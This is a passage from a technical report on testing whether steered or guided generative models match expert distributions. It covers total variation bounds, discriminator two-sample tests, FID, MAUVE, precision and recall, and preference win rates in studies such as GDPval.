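Comparing the steered scores with the expert's shows how far apart the two must still be. Nuti and colleagues do not report the expert models' own scores, but Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping*, list average returns for the expert data of 10,656 for HalfCheetah, 3,511 for Hopper and 4,921 for Walker2d. The D4RL scale sets a random policy to 0 and a reference expert to 100, and *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026)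 gives the values needed to convert returns to this scale. For HalfCheetah, the calculation is

100 × (10,656 + 280)/(12,135 + 280) = 88.1.

The same calculation gives 108.5 for Hopper and 107.2 for Walker2d. The steered scores appear to use this scale too. The last column below gives the smallest TV from the expert data consistent with the remaining gap, assuming every run scores between 0 and 120. A wider range would lower these figures.

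| Model and robot | Steered score | Expert data | Share of the gap closed | Smallest possible TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, HalfCheetah | 31.65 | 88.1 | 2% | 0.47 |
| Weak, Hopper | 27.04 | 108.5 | 3% | 0.68 |
| Weak, Walker2d | 38.40 | 107.2 | 13% | 0.57 |
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 69.32 | 88.1 | 35% | 0.16 |
| Medium, Hopper | 64.97 | 108.5 | 12% | 0.36 |
| Medium, Walker2d | 102.05 | 107.2 | 54% | 0.04 |

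The weak models are still far from the expert after steering. Steering reduced the lower bound on TV from 0.48 to 0.47 for HalfCheetah, from 0.70 to 0.68 for Hopper and from 0.66 to 0.57 for Walker2d. The true distances could be higher than these bounds, so they may have fallen by more, stayed the same or risen.

The medium Walker2d model nearly matches the expert's average score, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that it matches the expert's distribution. Its reward came from comparing the weak model with the expert, so even a perfect reward would give the medium model a target proportional to

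medium(x) × expert(x)/weak(x),

which is generally not the expert's distribution. Suppose that the weak, medium and expert models follow bell curves centered on 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. At a guidance scale of 1, the reward 2x moves the medium model's center from 1 to 3. If a higher number earns a higher score, the steered model now outscores the expert, but its TV from the expert is 0.38, the same as before steering.

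### A three-way comparison

The paper and its appendices do not directly compare steered samples with expert samples. A direct test would train a new discriminator to tell steered runs from expert runs, and compare its accuracy with that of two others. One would be trained to tell base runs from expert runs, to show how far apart the models were at the start. The other would be trained to tell apart two independent sets of expert runs, to show what accuracy to expect from a perfect match. All three should use the same kind of classifier and the same numbers of training and test runs.

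The experiment should cover several guidance scales, because the score can keep rising after the model has moved past the expert. In the original bell-curve example, a guidance scale of s moves the base model's center from 0 to 2s. The table gives the accuracy of the best possible discriminator between this model and the expert, assuming x is also the score.

| Guidance scale | Mean score | Accuracy against the expert |
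|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 76% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 84% |
| 3 | 6 | 98% |

At a scale of 2, the discriminator separates the steered model from the expert as easily as it separated the base model, although the average score has risen from 0 to 4. The bell curves keep their shape here because they have equal widths, but in other cases changing the scale can distort the distribution in more complicated ways. In a simulation with two bell curves, *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) found that weak guidance barely changed the distribution, while strong guidance concentrated the samples around the point the reward favoured.

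For an exact relative reward, the correct scale is 1. Nuti and colleagues' main results used scales of 0.2 for HalfCheetah, 0.4 for Hopper and 0.3 for Walker2d. These may be stronger than they look, because the program fitted the difference between the two models' average next steps instead of the difference between their directions, and the ratio of these differences changes with the noise level. Testing a range of scales would show whether any of them brings the model close to the expert.

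The comparison should cover both individual plans and complete runs. The theorem concerns plans, which span 32 time steps for Hopper and Walker2d, but the robot carries out only the first action of each plan before replanning. Comparing plans from the same starting states would test whether the steering works as the theory predicts. Comparing complete runs would test whether the robot behaves like the expert, since small differences between plans can take the robot to states the expert never reaches.

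A discriminator might distinguish both base and steered runs from expert runs with nearly 100% accuracy, perhaps by using small details of how the joints move. That accuracy would show that the steered model fails to match the expert, but not whether steering had brought it any closer. Repeating the comparison on a few broad features, such as speed, stride length and time before falling, could reveal partial progress, although a model could match the expert on those features and still differ in other ways.

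### Guided samples against an exact target

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) makes a related comparison, but its target is a reward-tilted distribution instead of an expert. It studies cases simple enough to calculate both the target and the guided distribution exactly. The guidance method it examines estimates the average of exp(reward) from a few randomly sampled completions, often only one.

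If the base model follows a bell curve centered on 0 with variance 1, and the reward is −(x − 2)² with β = 1, their formulas for one sampled finish give the following values.

| Distribution | Mean of x | Variance of x | Mean reward | TV from the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | −5 | 0.62 |
| Target | 1.33 | 0.33 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Guided model | 2.15 | 0.14 | −0.16 | 0.63 |

Guidance raises the average reward above the target's, but the guided model is no closer to the target than the base model was. It moves too far towards the best value of x and produces too little variety. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that this error shrinks only slowly as you sample more finishes. They instead weaken the reward early in sampling, when the finished output is still uncertain. In this example, raising the reward from a third of its full strength at the start to full strength at the end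 recovers the target exactly.

This adjustment does not help when steering has to change how often the model produces each of several separate groups of outputs. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider a base model that produces two equally common groups, with a reward that is constant within each group but higher in one. If the difference in reward divided by β is 2, the target produces the better group 88% of the time. Gradient guidance still produces it 50% of the time, because the reward has no slope to follow within either group. Choosing the best of three samples raises this to 87.5%, but choosing the best of ten raises it to 99.9%, far above the target. A robot planner with two ways of running could have the same problem, with steering that makes each gait faster but does not change how often the robot uses it.

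## Discriminator tests of indistinguishability

When an evaluator has only samples from an expert, the most direct test of a full match is to train a classifier to tell the expert's outputs from the model's. If the two distributions are identical, no classifier can do better than guessing on outputs it has not seen. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, analysed this procedure, which needs no reward, no formula for the target and no access to the model's probabilities. It has five steps:

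1. Pool equal numbers of outputs from the expert and the model.
2. Label each output 0 if it came from the expert and 1 if it came from the model.
3. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a held-out test set.
4. Train a classifier, the discriminator, on the training set to estimate the probability that an output came from the model.
5. Measure how often the discriminator labels held-out outputs correctly, and compare this accuracy with chance.

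If the distributions match, a discriminator has a 50% chance of labelling each held-out output correctly. Its accuracy on n held-out outputs then averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 outputs. An accuracy of 53% on 1,000 outputs is 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 3% of the time. Significance at the usual 5% level requires an accuracy of about 52.6%.

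Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derived the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a real difference. If the discriminator's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power at the 5% threshold is approximately

Φ((ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a true accuracy of 53%, a test on 1,000 outputs detects the difference only 60% of the time, while a test on 5,000 almost always does. Detecting a true accuracy of 51% nine times in ten takes about 21,000 outputs. Expert outputs are often scarce, and the evaluator has to divide them between training and testing. More training data can make the discriminator more accurate, while more test data makes a small advantage over chance easier to detect.

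### The best possible discriminator

When both sources are equally common, the best discriminator assigns each output to whichever source produces it more often. Its accuracy is

½ × Σ max(expert(x), model(x)).

The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them. Summed over all outputs, the averages come to 1 and the half-differences come to the total variation distance (TV), so the best possible accuracy is

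(1 + TV) / 2.

Apart from sampling error, a discriminator accuracy of *a* implies a total variation distance (TV) of at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 53% suggests a TV of at least 0.06, but with only 1,000 held-out outputs, the lower confidence limit for that bound is less than 0.01.

In the four-output example, the base model and the A-or-D model both have a TV of 0.6 from the expert. The best discriminator is therefore right 80% of the time against either one, although the base model's average reward is 0.35 and the A-or-D model's is 0.9. Against the A-or-D model, the discriminator labels B and C as expert and A and D as model, correctly classifying 60% of the expert's outputs and all of the model's.

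A discriminator given only the reward of each output tests whether the model's reward distribution matches the target's. For the model that produces A 80% of the time and C 20%, this discriminator's accuracy cannot exceed 50%, while one given the outputs can reach 70%.

The discriminator's confidence in each label helps locate the differences. An ideal discriminator's odds that x came from the expert are expert(x)/model(x). *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) recommends plotting these ratios, because very large values mark outputs that the model produces too rarely. In the A-or-D example, the ratio is infinite for B and C, which the model never produces, and zero for D, which the expert never produces. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the classifier's estimates can also serve as approximate importance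 weights when the true probabilities are unavailable.

### What the accuracy shows

An accuracy reliably above chance on held-out data shows that the distributions differ, provided that the evaluator collected both sets of samples in the same way. An accuracy near 50% is much weaker evidence that they match. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) fitted a single bell curve to data from a mixture of bell curves. The best possible accuracy was 65%, which corresponds to a TV of 0.3. Their neural network discriminator scored about 50% when it had too few samples or too few hidden units. They warn that people who want their model to pass can get a good result by putting too little effort into the discriminator.

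*Conformal C2ST* (2025) makes the test more robust to a weak discriminator. It can make better use of partial information, but no discriminator-based test can detect a difference that the discriminator has learned nothing about.

A model can also pass by copying its training data. *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (Rafi, Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that returns real examples with tiny changes. A discriminator could not separate its outputs from real data, even though the generator produces nothing new. Suppose a model has memorised a million expert outputs and returns one at random each time. A sample of 1,000 will more often than not contain no repeats, so it looks like a fresh sample from the expert. Yet if the expert almost never repeats an output, the TV between the model and the expert is close to 1. An evaluator can check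 for copying by comparing how close generated outputs and new expert outputs are to their nearest training examples.

### Controls

A same-source control runs the whole procedure on two independent samples from one source, so the discriminator's accuracy should be about 50%. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports this control for two image generators and three discriminator architectures, with all six accuracies between 50.1% and 50.8%. If each test used 20,000 images, as the paper's experiments with small photographs did, the highest is 2.3 standard deviations above chance. The excess could come from luck or from choosing the best version of a discriminator by its test accuracy. Either way, it is safer to compare a result with the control than with exactly 50%.

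A discriminator's accuracy can depend heavily on its architecture. In a comparison of real photographs with images from the diffusion model EDM2-XXL, You et al. found accuracies of 99.7%, 95.2% and 86.4% for three architectures. Each accuracy gives only a lower bound on the TV, so the highest is the most informative. But an evaluator who tries three discriminators and reports the best has up to a 14% chance of a false alarm, if the tests are independent and each uses the 5% threshold. With 1,000 held-out outputs, correcting for three attempts raises the threshold from 52.6% to 53.4%, so an accuracy of 53% would no longer count as a detection. The evaluator can avoid this correction by choosing the discriminator on separate validation data and using the test set once.

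An evaluator can check whether a discriminator is strong enough by planting known differences for it to detect. Rafi and colleagues made barely visible changes to images of handwritten digits, including a very slight blur and a reduction from 256 shades of grey to 64. Their discriminators told the altered images from the originals with over 90% accuracy. For a guided model, it makes sense to plant the errors that guidance is likely to cause. For example, the evaluator could take a second sample from the expert and replace a tenth of it with outputs of a kind that the expert never produces. This creates a TV of 0.1, so a good discriminator should reach about 55% accuracy.

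The two sources also need the same mix of prompts. If 60% of the expert's prompts are about cooking but only 40% of the model's are, a discriminator can reach 60% accuracy by recognising the topic. *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (Chen and Lei, 2026) avoids the equivalent problem when testing models that predict labels by pairing each input with both its real label and one drawn from the model's predictions. Outputs that share a prompt should all go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the discriminator may succeed by memorising prompts.

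Differences in length can have a large effect on the results. *GEMCo* (2026) created synthetic counselling conversations to stand in for confidential ones, and compared them with real ones using MAUVE, a measure explained below that gives 1 for indistinguishable texts and 0 for texts with nothing in common. Comparing the shorter half of the real messages with the longer half gave a score of only 0.060. Real and synthetic messages matched for length still scored only 0.196, so length did not explain the whole difference. Length can also be an error in itself, since a model that always writes twice as much as the expert does not match the expert. Testing with and without length matching separates this error from the others.

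### Images that people find convincing

You et al. applied the test to diffusion models whose images often look real to people. On 256-pixel photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, three discriminators distinguished real images from those generated by U-ViT-H/2 with accuracies of 98.1%, 99.9% and 99.95%. The discriminators needed only 50,000 images from each source to exceed 99.5%, less than a tenth of the number the generator trained on. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, ranged from 89.4% to nearly 100%.

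In a study by You et al., volunteers tried to distinguish images made by two generators, U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2. Their answers were close to random guesses, while one discriminator was right 99.7% of the time. Human judgement is therefore a poor test of whether two distributions fully match, though it may be the right test when the images only need to convince people.

Discriminators had more trouble telling apart two models from the same family, EDM2-XS and EDM2-XXL. Accuracies were only 57%, 60% and 75%, even though the models differ in size and visual quality. The two models may share errors that distinguish them from real images, so a guided model that is hard to distinguish from its base model can still be far from the expert.

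Rafi and colleagues (October 2026) asked how much of an image has to be removed before real and generated images become indistinguishable. They applied each transformation to both kinds of image and trained new discriminators for each one. Their main experiment used FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, and 70,000 images from each of three generators trained on it. The table gives the accuracy of the best discriminator.

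| What remained of the 256 × 256 image | StyleGAN2 | VD VAE | Latent diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Whole face, shrunk to 16 × 16 | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Whole face, shrunk to 4 × 4 | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Whole face, shrunk to one pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| A 4 × 4 piece of the original | 96.3% | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Whole face, very heavily blurred | 63.0% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
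| Outlines only | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Map of facial regions | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

Much of the difference between real and generated images is in fine texture. A discriminator can identify a StyleGAN2 face 96.3% of the time from sixteen neighbouring pixels, but only 58.4% of the time from sixteen pixels that summarise the whole face. Texture doesn't explain everything, because a face shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels loses nearly all its fine detail and is still easy to classify. You et al. found a similar pattern with U-ViT-H/2, where discriminators had difficulty only when a filter left nothing but the coarsest variations in brightness and colour.

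Rafi and colleagues treat accuracies between 50% and 55% as chance, which is too lenient. With a fifth of the images held out, each test used 28,000 images, so the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.3 percentage points. An accuracy of 52.6% is therefore almost nine standard deviations above chance, so even images reduced to a single pixel, which retains little more than a face's average colour, show a small mismatch.

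The results for facial regions and landmarks are harder to interpret because other neural networks extracted these features, and fine texture in the generated images might have affected those networks' output. The discriminators may have detected this effect rather than a real difference in the shapes of the faces.

Discriminators could also separate real from generated images in degraded versions of Rafi and colleagues' other three datasets. On MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, they identified images from the generator ACGAN 80% of the time after a heavy blur, and about two-thirds of the time after shrinking to 5 × 5 pixels. A second collection of faces, CelebA, gave similar results. GenImage pairs about 168,000 ImageNet photographs with equally many images from each of several text-to-image systems. Shrinking these images to 16 × 16 pixels left accuracies of 78% for Midjourney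 and 90% to 91% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong. Shrinking them to a single pixel left accuracies between 59% and 69%.

The GenImage results are weaker evidence of a failure to learn, because the GenImage generators were built to follow text prompts, not to reproduce ImageNet. Their images can differ from ImageNet's in typical colours and composition even if they match the generators' training data. The face generators provide a fairer test because they were trained on the same collection that supplied the real images. All the generators date from 2023 or earlier, so the experiments do not show how current ones would perform.

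### If every model fails

These results suggest that the test may not be useful for choosing or approving a model if it rejects every one because of details that nobody can see. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, show that the problem also arises without texture. They fitted a bell curve to samples from a standard bell curve, so the model could match it perfectly. Tests still rejected the model once there were more test samples than training samples.

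A finite training set never determines a model exactly. With 1,000 training samples, the fitted mean is typically wrong by about 0.03 standard deviations. The average of 100,000 test samples has a standard error of 0.003, so a simple test detects a discrepancy of ten standard errors. Yet this error produces a total variation distance of only about 0.013.

Small errors also accumulate across dimensions. Bischoff and colleagues consider a model that is off by a quarter of a standard deviation in every dimension. If the dimensions are independent, the best accuracy a discriminator can reach is 55% with one dimension, 89% with 100 and over 99% with 400. A plot of any single dimension would look nearly right, but the high accuracy is correct because the joint distributions are easy to tell apart.

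Badaracco and colleagues respond by testing whether the data are compatible with the range of models that different training samples could have produced, rather than whether the fitted model is exact. In the bell-curve experiment, this test did not reject the model even with a million test samples. The method needs a good estimate of the uncertainty in the model's parameters, which they obtain for mixtures of bell curves in a few dimensions. Their attempt to use several neural networks in the same way underestimated the uncertainty, so the method is not yet a solution for large language or image models.

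Another response is to test only the features that matter for the intended use, such as the broad features of a robot's run suggested earlier. Hiding information cannot increase a discriminator's best possible accuracy, so a mismatch on these features means the full distributions differ too, though they may still differ even if these features match. The evaluator should choose the features before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to keep removing information until the model passes.

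Fixed features can also come from a neural network. You et al. trained linear discriminators on features from two networks that had learned from ImageNet without labels. These discriminators distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from images generated by EDM with 65% and 68% accuracy, while discriminators trained on the images themselves reached between 89% and 98%. Both tests used the same generator, so part of the gap in accuracy comes from what the fixed features and a linear rule leave out.

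Testing up to a stated tolerance δ allows for small errors without hiding information. Chen and Lei test whether the separation between two sources, measured by the AUC, is below δ. The AUC is the probability that a discriminator gives a randomly chosen model output a higher "model" score than a randomly chosen expert output, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. With TV defined as in this report, their bounds show that the best possible AUC exceeds 0.5 by at least half the TV and at most the full TV. In the A-or-D example, the best AUC is 0.82, which exceeds 0.5 by 0.32, within the bounds of 0.3 and 0.6.

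The same idea works with accuracy. If an evaluator accepts a TV of up to 0.1, the best discriminator can be right up to 55% of the time. With 1,000 held-out outputs, an accuracy above about 57.6% would show that the model exceeds this tolerance. A lower accuracy would not show that the model is within the tolerance, because a better discriminator might exist. Chen and Lei relate their method to outcome indistinguishability, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness. It fixes a class of discriminators in advance and requires that none of them has an advantage above the tolerance. This is a weaker claim than a small TV, but it specifies which discriminators it covers.

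Limiting the total variation (TV) distance between the model and the expert does not always limit harm. A harmful output that the model produces once in 1,000 times and the expert never produces raises the best possible discriminator accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

The three-way comparison described earlier can also test whether guidance brought the base model closer to the expert. If accuracy falls from 80% for the base model to 76% for the guided model, with 1,000 held-out outputs in each test, the change is about 2.2 standard errors. This is reasonable evidence that the guided model is harder to distinguish from the expert, but it doesn't prove that the TV fell. Each accuracy gives only a lower bound on the TV, and the guided model's errors might be harder for the discriminator to learn.

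When discriminator accuracy is close to 100% for two generators at full resolution, removing detail from the images can make the generators easier to compare. At 16 × 16 pixels, for example, accuracy is 78% for Midjourney and 91% for Wukong. Rafi and colleagues suggest ranking generators by how soon their images become indistinguishable from real ones as more detail is removed, although training new discriminators at every stage takes a lot of computation.

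### Kernel tests and Fréchet distances

Other measures compare samples without training a new discriminator. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) computes features of every output and compares their averages between the two sources. As Bischoff and colleagues explain, using only the value of each output compares means, while adding its square also compares variances. A kernel, which is a function that measures the similarity of two outputs, can include infinitely many such features without computing them. The squared MMD is then

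average similarity within the expert's outputs + average similarity within the model's − 2 × average similarity between the two.

With a suitable kernel, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero only if the distributions match. In practice, the result depends on how quickly the kernel's measure of similarity falls with distance. If it falls too quickly, each output resembles only itself, and if it falls too slowly, all outputs look alike. Either way, MMD is close to zero for any two distributions. Learning the features from the data can avoid this. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared conference papers on Bayesian methods with papers on deep learning, their neural-network discriminator detected the difference in every trial, and a standard MMD test detected it in 91%.

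The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the usual measure for image generators. It uses an image-recognition network to turn each image into a list of features, summarises each source by the mean and covariance of these features, and computes the distance between two bell curves with those summaries. For a single feature, the formula is

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)².

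A model that produces only −1 and 1, equally often, therefore has a distance of 0 from a standard bell curve, although the two distributions do not overlap. Discriminators can detect such differences. U-ViT-H/2 had a low FID of 2.29, but its images were easy to distinguish from real photographs, as described above.

FID values also depend on the feature network. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) estimated the distance for the StyleGAN-XL generator as 1.9 with the standard network, 9.9 with a second and 206.7 with a third. The usual FID estimate is also biased when samples are limited, and *HistoFID* (2026) notes that this bias differs between models, so it can change their ranking. It addresses this by using the same number of samples in the comparison and in the reference used to judge the result.

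Drawing more samples from one trained model does not show how much a result would vary if the model were retrained. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same image model 25 times with different random seeds and drew ten sets of images from each version. FID averaged 34.74, with a standard deviation of 0.44 between versions and 0.14 between sets of images from the same version. They recommend treating FID differences below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Similarly, a discriminator test on one guided model shows whether that model matches the target, but if the guidance method involves training, a claim about the method needs tests on several training runs.

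### MAUVE for text

MAUVE is a related measure for text. As *SOL* (2026) explains, it represents each text by a list of features, groups the texts from both sources into clusters and counts how often texts from each source fall into each cluster. It then uses KL divergences to compare each source's frequencies with mixtures of the two. The resulting curve reflects two kinds of error, producing text the model should not and failing to produce text it should, but the reported score combines them into a single number.

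The score depends on the number of samples and clusters. *SOL* found that the score had not stabilised even with 5,000 samples at the standard setting, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) concludes that scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same number of samples. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) points out that even two samples from the same distribution need not score 1. An evaluator should therefore split the expert's texts in half and measure the score between the halves, using the same sample size as in the main test.

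MAUVE can also miss large changes. When the features come from the end of a text, as they often do, replacing random words near the beginning hardly affects the score. *SOL* reproduced this failure. A guided model that opened every answer unnaturally might therefore score well.

### Separating quality from range

A single distance does not show whether a model produces bad outputs or leaves out good ones. *CADMA* (2026) notes this limitation for FID and the related kernel-based metric CMMD. Precision and recall, introduced earlier for images, measure the two errors separately. The table applies them to the four-output example, where precision counts the model's outputs that the expert could also produce, and recall counts the expert's outputs that the model could also produce.

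| | Mean reward | Best discriminator accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.35 | 80% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mild guidance | 0.75 | 60% | 0.9 | 1 |
| A or D | 0.9 | 80% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| A or C | 0.9 | 70% | 1 | 0.6 |
| Always A | 1 | 80% | 1 | 0.4 |

The base model and the model that always produces A are equally easy to distinguish from the expert, but for opposite reasons. Half of the base model's outputs are ones the expert would never produce, while the other model never produces 60% of the expert's outputs. Guidance often raises precision but lowers recall, as it did in Dhariwal and Nichol's image experiments.

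These versions of precision and recall ignore how often the model produces each output. A model that produced B once in 10,000 outputs would get full credit for including it. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) argues for reporting a curve, which keeps frequency information that a single pair of numbers loses. Most researchers still report the pair and estimate it by checking whether each sample from one source lies close enough to samples from the other.

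Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six such pairs of measures on artificial distributions with known differences. They ran 14 checks of whether each measure responds correctly to the property it is supposed to capture. The measures of quality passed at most nine checks, and the measures of range at most seven. Every measure failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. The best-known measure of recall detected when a model dropped nine of ten groups of outputs one by one, but not when the model made all nine gradually rarer, which is a likely effect of reward guidance.

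Räisä and colleagues acknowledge that real data are more complicated than their examples, but argue that a measure that fails on simple cases is unlikely to work on harder ones. They advise against using any of these measures to judge a model's absolute quality, because the best achievable value changes with the dimension and the amount of data. In one of their checks, a score of about 0.5 was the best possible result in 64 dimensions but indicated a poor model in lower dimensions. The measures are more useful for comparing a base model with its guided version on equal numbers of samples. If precision rose and recall fell, that would suggest that guidance had removed good outputs along with bad ones.

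## Comparing model output with expert output

Evaluators often have people, rather than a trained discriminator, compare a model's answers with an expert's. In a blind preference test, a judge sees an unlabeled answer from each and says which is better. In a blind identification test, the judge says which answer came from the expert. Evaluators can also have the model predict the answer the expert gave, or measure features of both sets of answers, such as length or emotional tone.

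These comparisons bear on different claims. Preference tests measure quality, so they bear on reward improvement and parity. Identification tests bear on a full match, because any difference the judge notices can reveal which output is the model's. Prediction also bears on a full match, but it mostly tests whether the model can predict the expert's most likely choice. Comparing features tests for a match only on those features, so comparing rewards tests for a reward-distribution match.

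The table applies preference, identification and prediction to the four-output example. The judge prefers the output with the higher reward, and the win rate counts a tie in reward as half a win. The identification column shows how often the best possible judge would pick out the expert's output from a pair. The last column shows how often the model's output matches an independent draw from the expert.

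| | Win rate | Wins or ties | Best identification | Same output as expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 50% | 84% | 50% | 36% |
| Base model | 15% | 26% | 85% | 14% |
| Mild guidance | 39% | 66% | 61% | 30% |
| A or D | 54% | 90% | 82% | 36% |
| A or C | 50% | 84% | 74% | 36% |
| Always A | 60% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

A model that fully matches the expert wins 50% of the time, because swapping the two sources would change nothing. The A-or-C model also wins 50% of the time, although it never produces B. The A-or-D model has the same average reward as the expert but wins 54% of the time, because the win rate doesn't depend on the size of each win or loss.

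### What a win rate shows

A win rate can be treated as an average reward. If each output's new reward is its chance of beating a random expert output, with ties counted as half, then the model's average is its win rate and the expert's average is 50%. A preference test therefore tests for mean-reward parity under this new reward rather than the original one.

Since the new reward lies between 0 and 1, the earlier bound applies, and the TV is at least the difference between the win rate and 50%. A win rate of 75% or 25% therefore implies a TV of at least 0.25. The bound holds even if judges make mistakes or guess the source from the style, provided that they see the pairs in random order and without labels. A win rate well above 50% suggests that the model's output is good, but it also means that the model doesn't fully match the expert distribution.

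A win rate of exactly 50% is consistent with any total variation (TV) distance from 0 to 1 between the model's outputs and the expert's. If the model always produces A and the expert always produces B, the TV distance is 1, but a judge who likes both equally or flips a coin will still produce a 50% win rate.

The score also depends on how a study counts ties. Some studies report "wins or ties", which counts a tie as a full success. A model that fully matches the experts then scores 50% plus half the tie rate, or 84% in the example.

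### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) introduced a large preference test of this kind from OpenAI. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average.

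For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables, spending over an hour on each comparison. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models, won or tied against the expert's work 47.6% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe the best models as approaching parity with experts, but counting ties as wins makes the models look closer to parity than they were. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, counting each tie as half a win would lower Claude's figure to 42.6%.

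GDPval scores have since risen sharply. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with professionals, against 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model that matched the professionals would win as often as it lost. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it could match them only if it won 15.1% and tied the other 69.8%. OpenAI's table doesn't separate wins from ties. If ties made up 20%, the win rate was 74.9%, counting each tie as half a win, and the TV distance between the model's output and the professionals' is at least about 0.25, ignoring sampling error. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch page for a newer model, lists other tests of professional work but no GDPval score.

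The original study contains direct evidence that model output did not fully match expert output. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders may have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. These clues could make a model easy to identify even if its win rate were 50%.

A win rate also counts a slightly weaker deliverable and a dangerous one as the same loss. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. About 3% of all those reviewed were catastrophic, a category that includes errors such as a wrong diagnosis. A model could improve its win rate on ordinary tasks while making such errors more often than any professional would.

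### Length, polish and unreliable judges

Presentation can change a win rate even when the underlying analysis stays the same. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them for errors. Black squares had previously appeared in more than half of its PDFs. The prompt eliminated them and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. An employer would reasonably prefer a readable document, so this is an improvement in quality, but it is weak evidence about whether the model reasons like a professional.

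Length can have a similar effect. If judges choose the longer of two equally good reports 60% of the time, a model that matches the expert in quality but always writes more will win 60% of comparisons. A model with weaker analysis could still win 50% by writing more. To measure quality without this bias, evaluators can match the reports for length, as in discriminator tests, or ask about accuracy and presentation separately.

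Disagreement between judges also affects the result. Agreement between GDPval's expert graders was 70.8%, on a measure that gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other doesn't. Suppose there are no ties, one deliverable in each pair is truly better, and each grader independently identifies it with the same probability. That probability would have to be about 82% to produce this level of agreement. Expected win rates would then range from about 18% for a model whose work was always worse to about 82% for one whose work was always better.

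Errors of this kind pull every win rate towards 50%, which can make unequal sources look equal. The effect varies between models. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the study, won only 12.5% of the time, below the simple calculation's minimum of 18%, so graders must have judged its work more reliably than the calculation assumes. Patwardhan and colleagues also found more agreement about weaker models. Graders are therefore least reliable for strong models, which are the most likely to be called equal to experts.

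### Fiction that readers prefer

Fiction provides an unusually clear comparison of preference with identification. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) degree to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT on each author's complete works.

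Readers saw pairs of passages, one by an MFA writer and one by a model, and chose which was better written and which imitated the author more closely. The readers were 516 college-educated members of the public and 28 people with MFA training. The MFA-trained readers had also written the human passages, but they never judged their own. The two groups made 10,920 judgements in total.

The paper reports its main results as odds ratios, which look more extreme than the win rates behind them. Each ratio is the odds of choosing the AI passage divided by the odds of choosing the human one. Since readers had to choose one or the other, this equals the square of p/(1 − p), where p is the AI's win rate. For an odds ratio of 8.16, the square root is 2.86, which corresponds to a win rate of 74%. In the table, the win rates for prompted models come from this calculation, and those for fine-tuned models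 are the paper's own estimates.

| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| AI chosen for style, MFA readers | 29% | 74% |
| AI chosen for quality, MFA readers | 27% | 58% |
| AI chosen for style, general readers | 51% | 80% |
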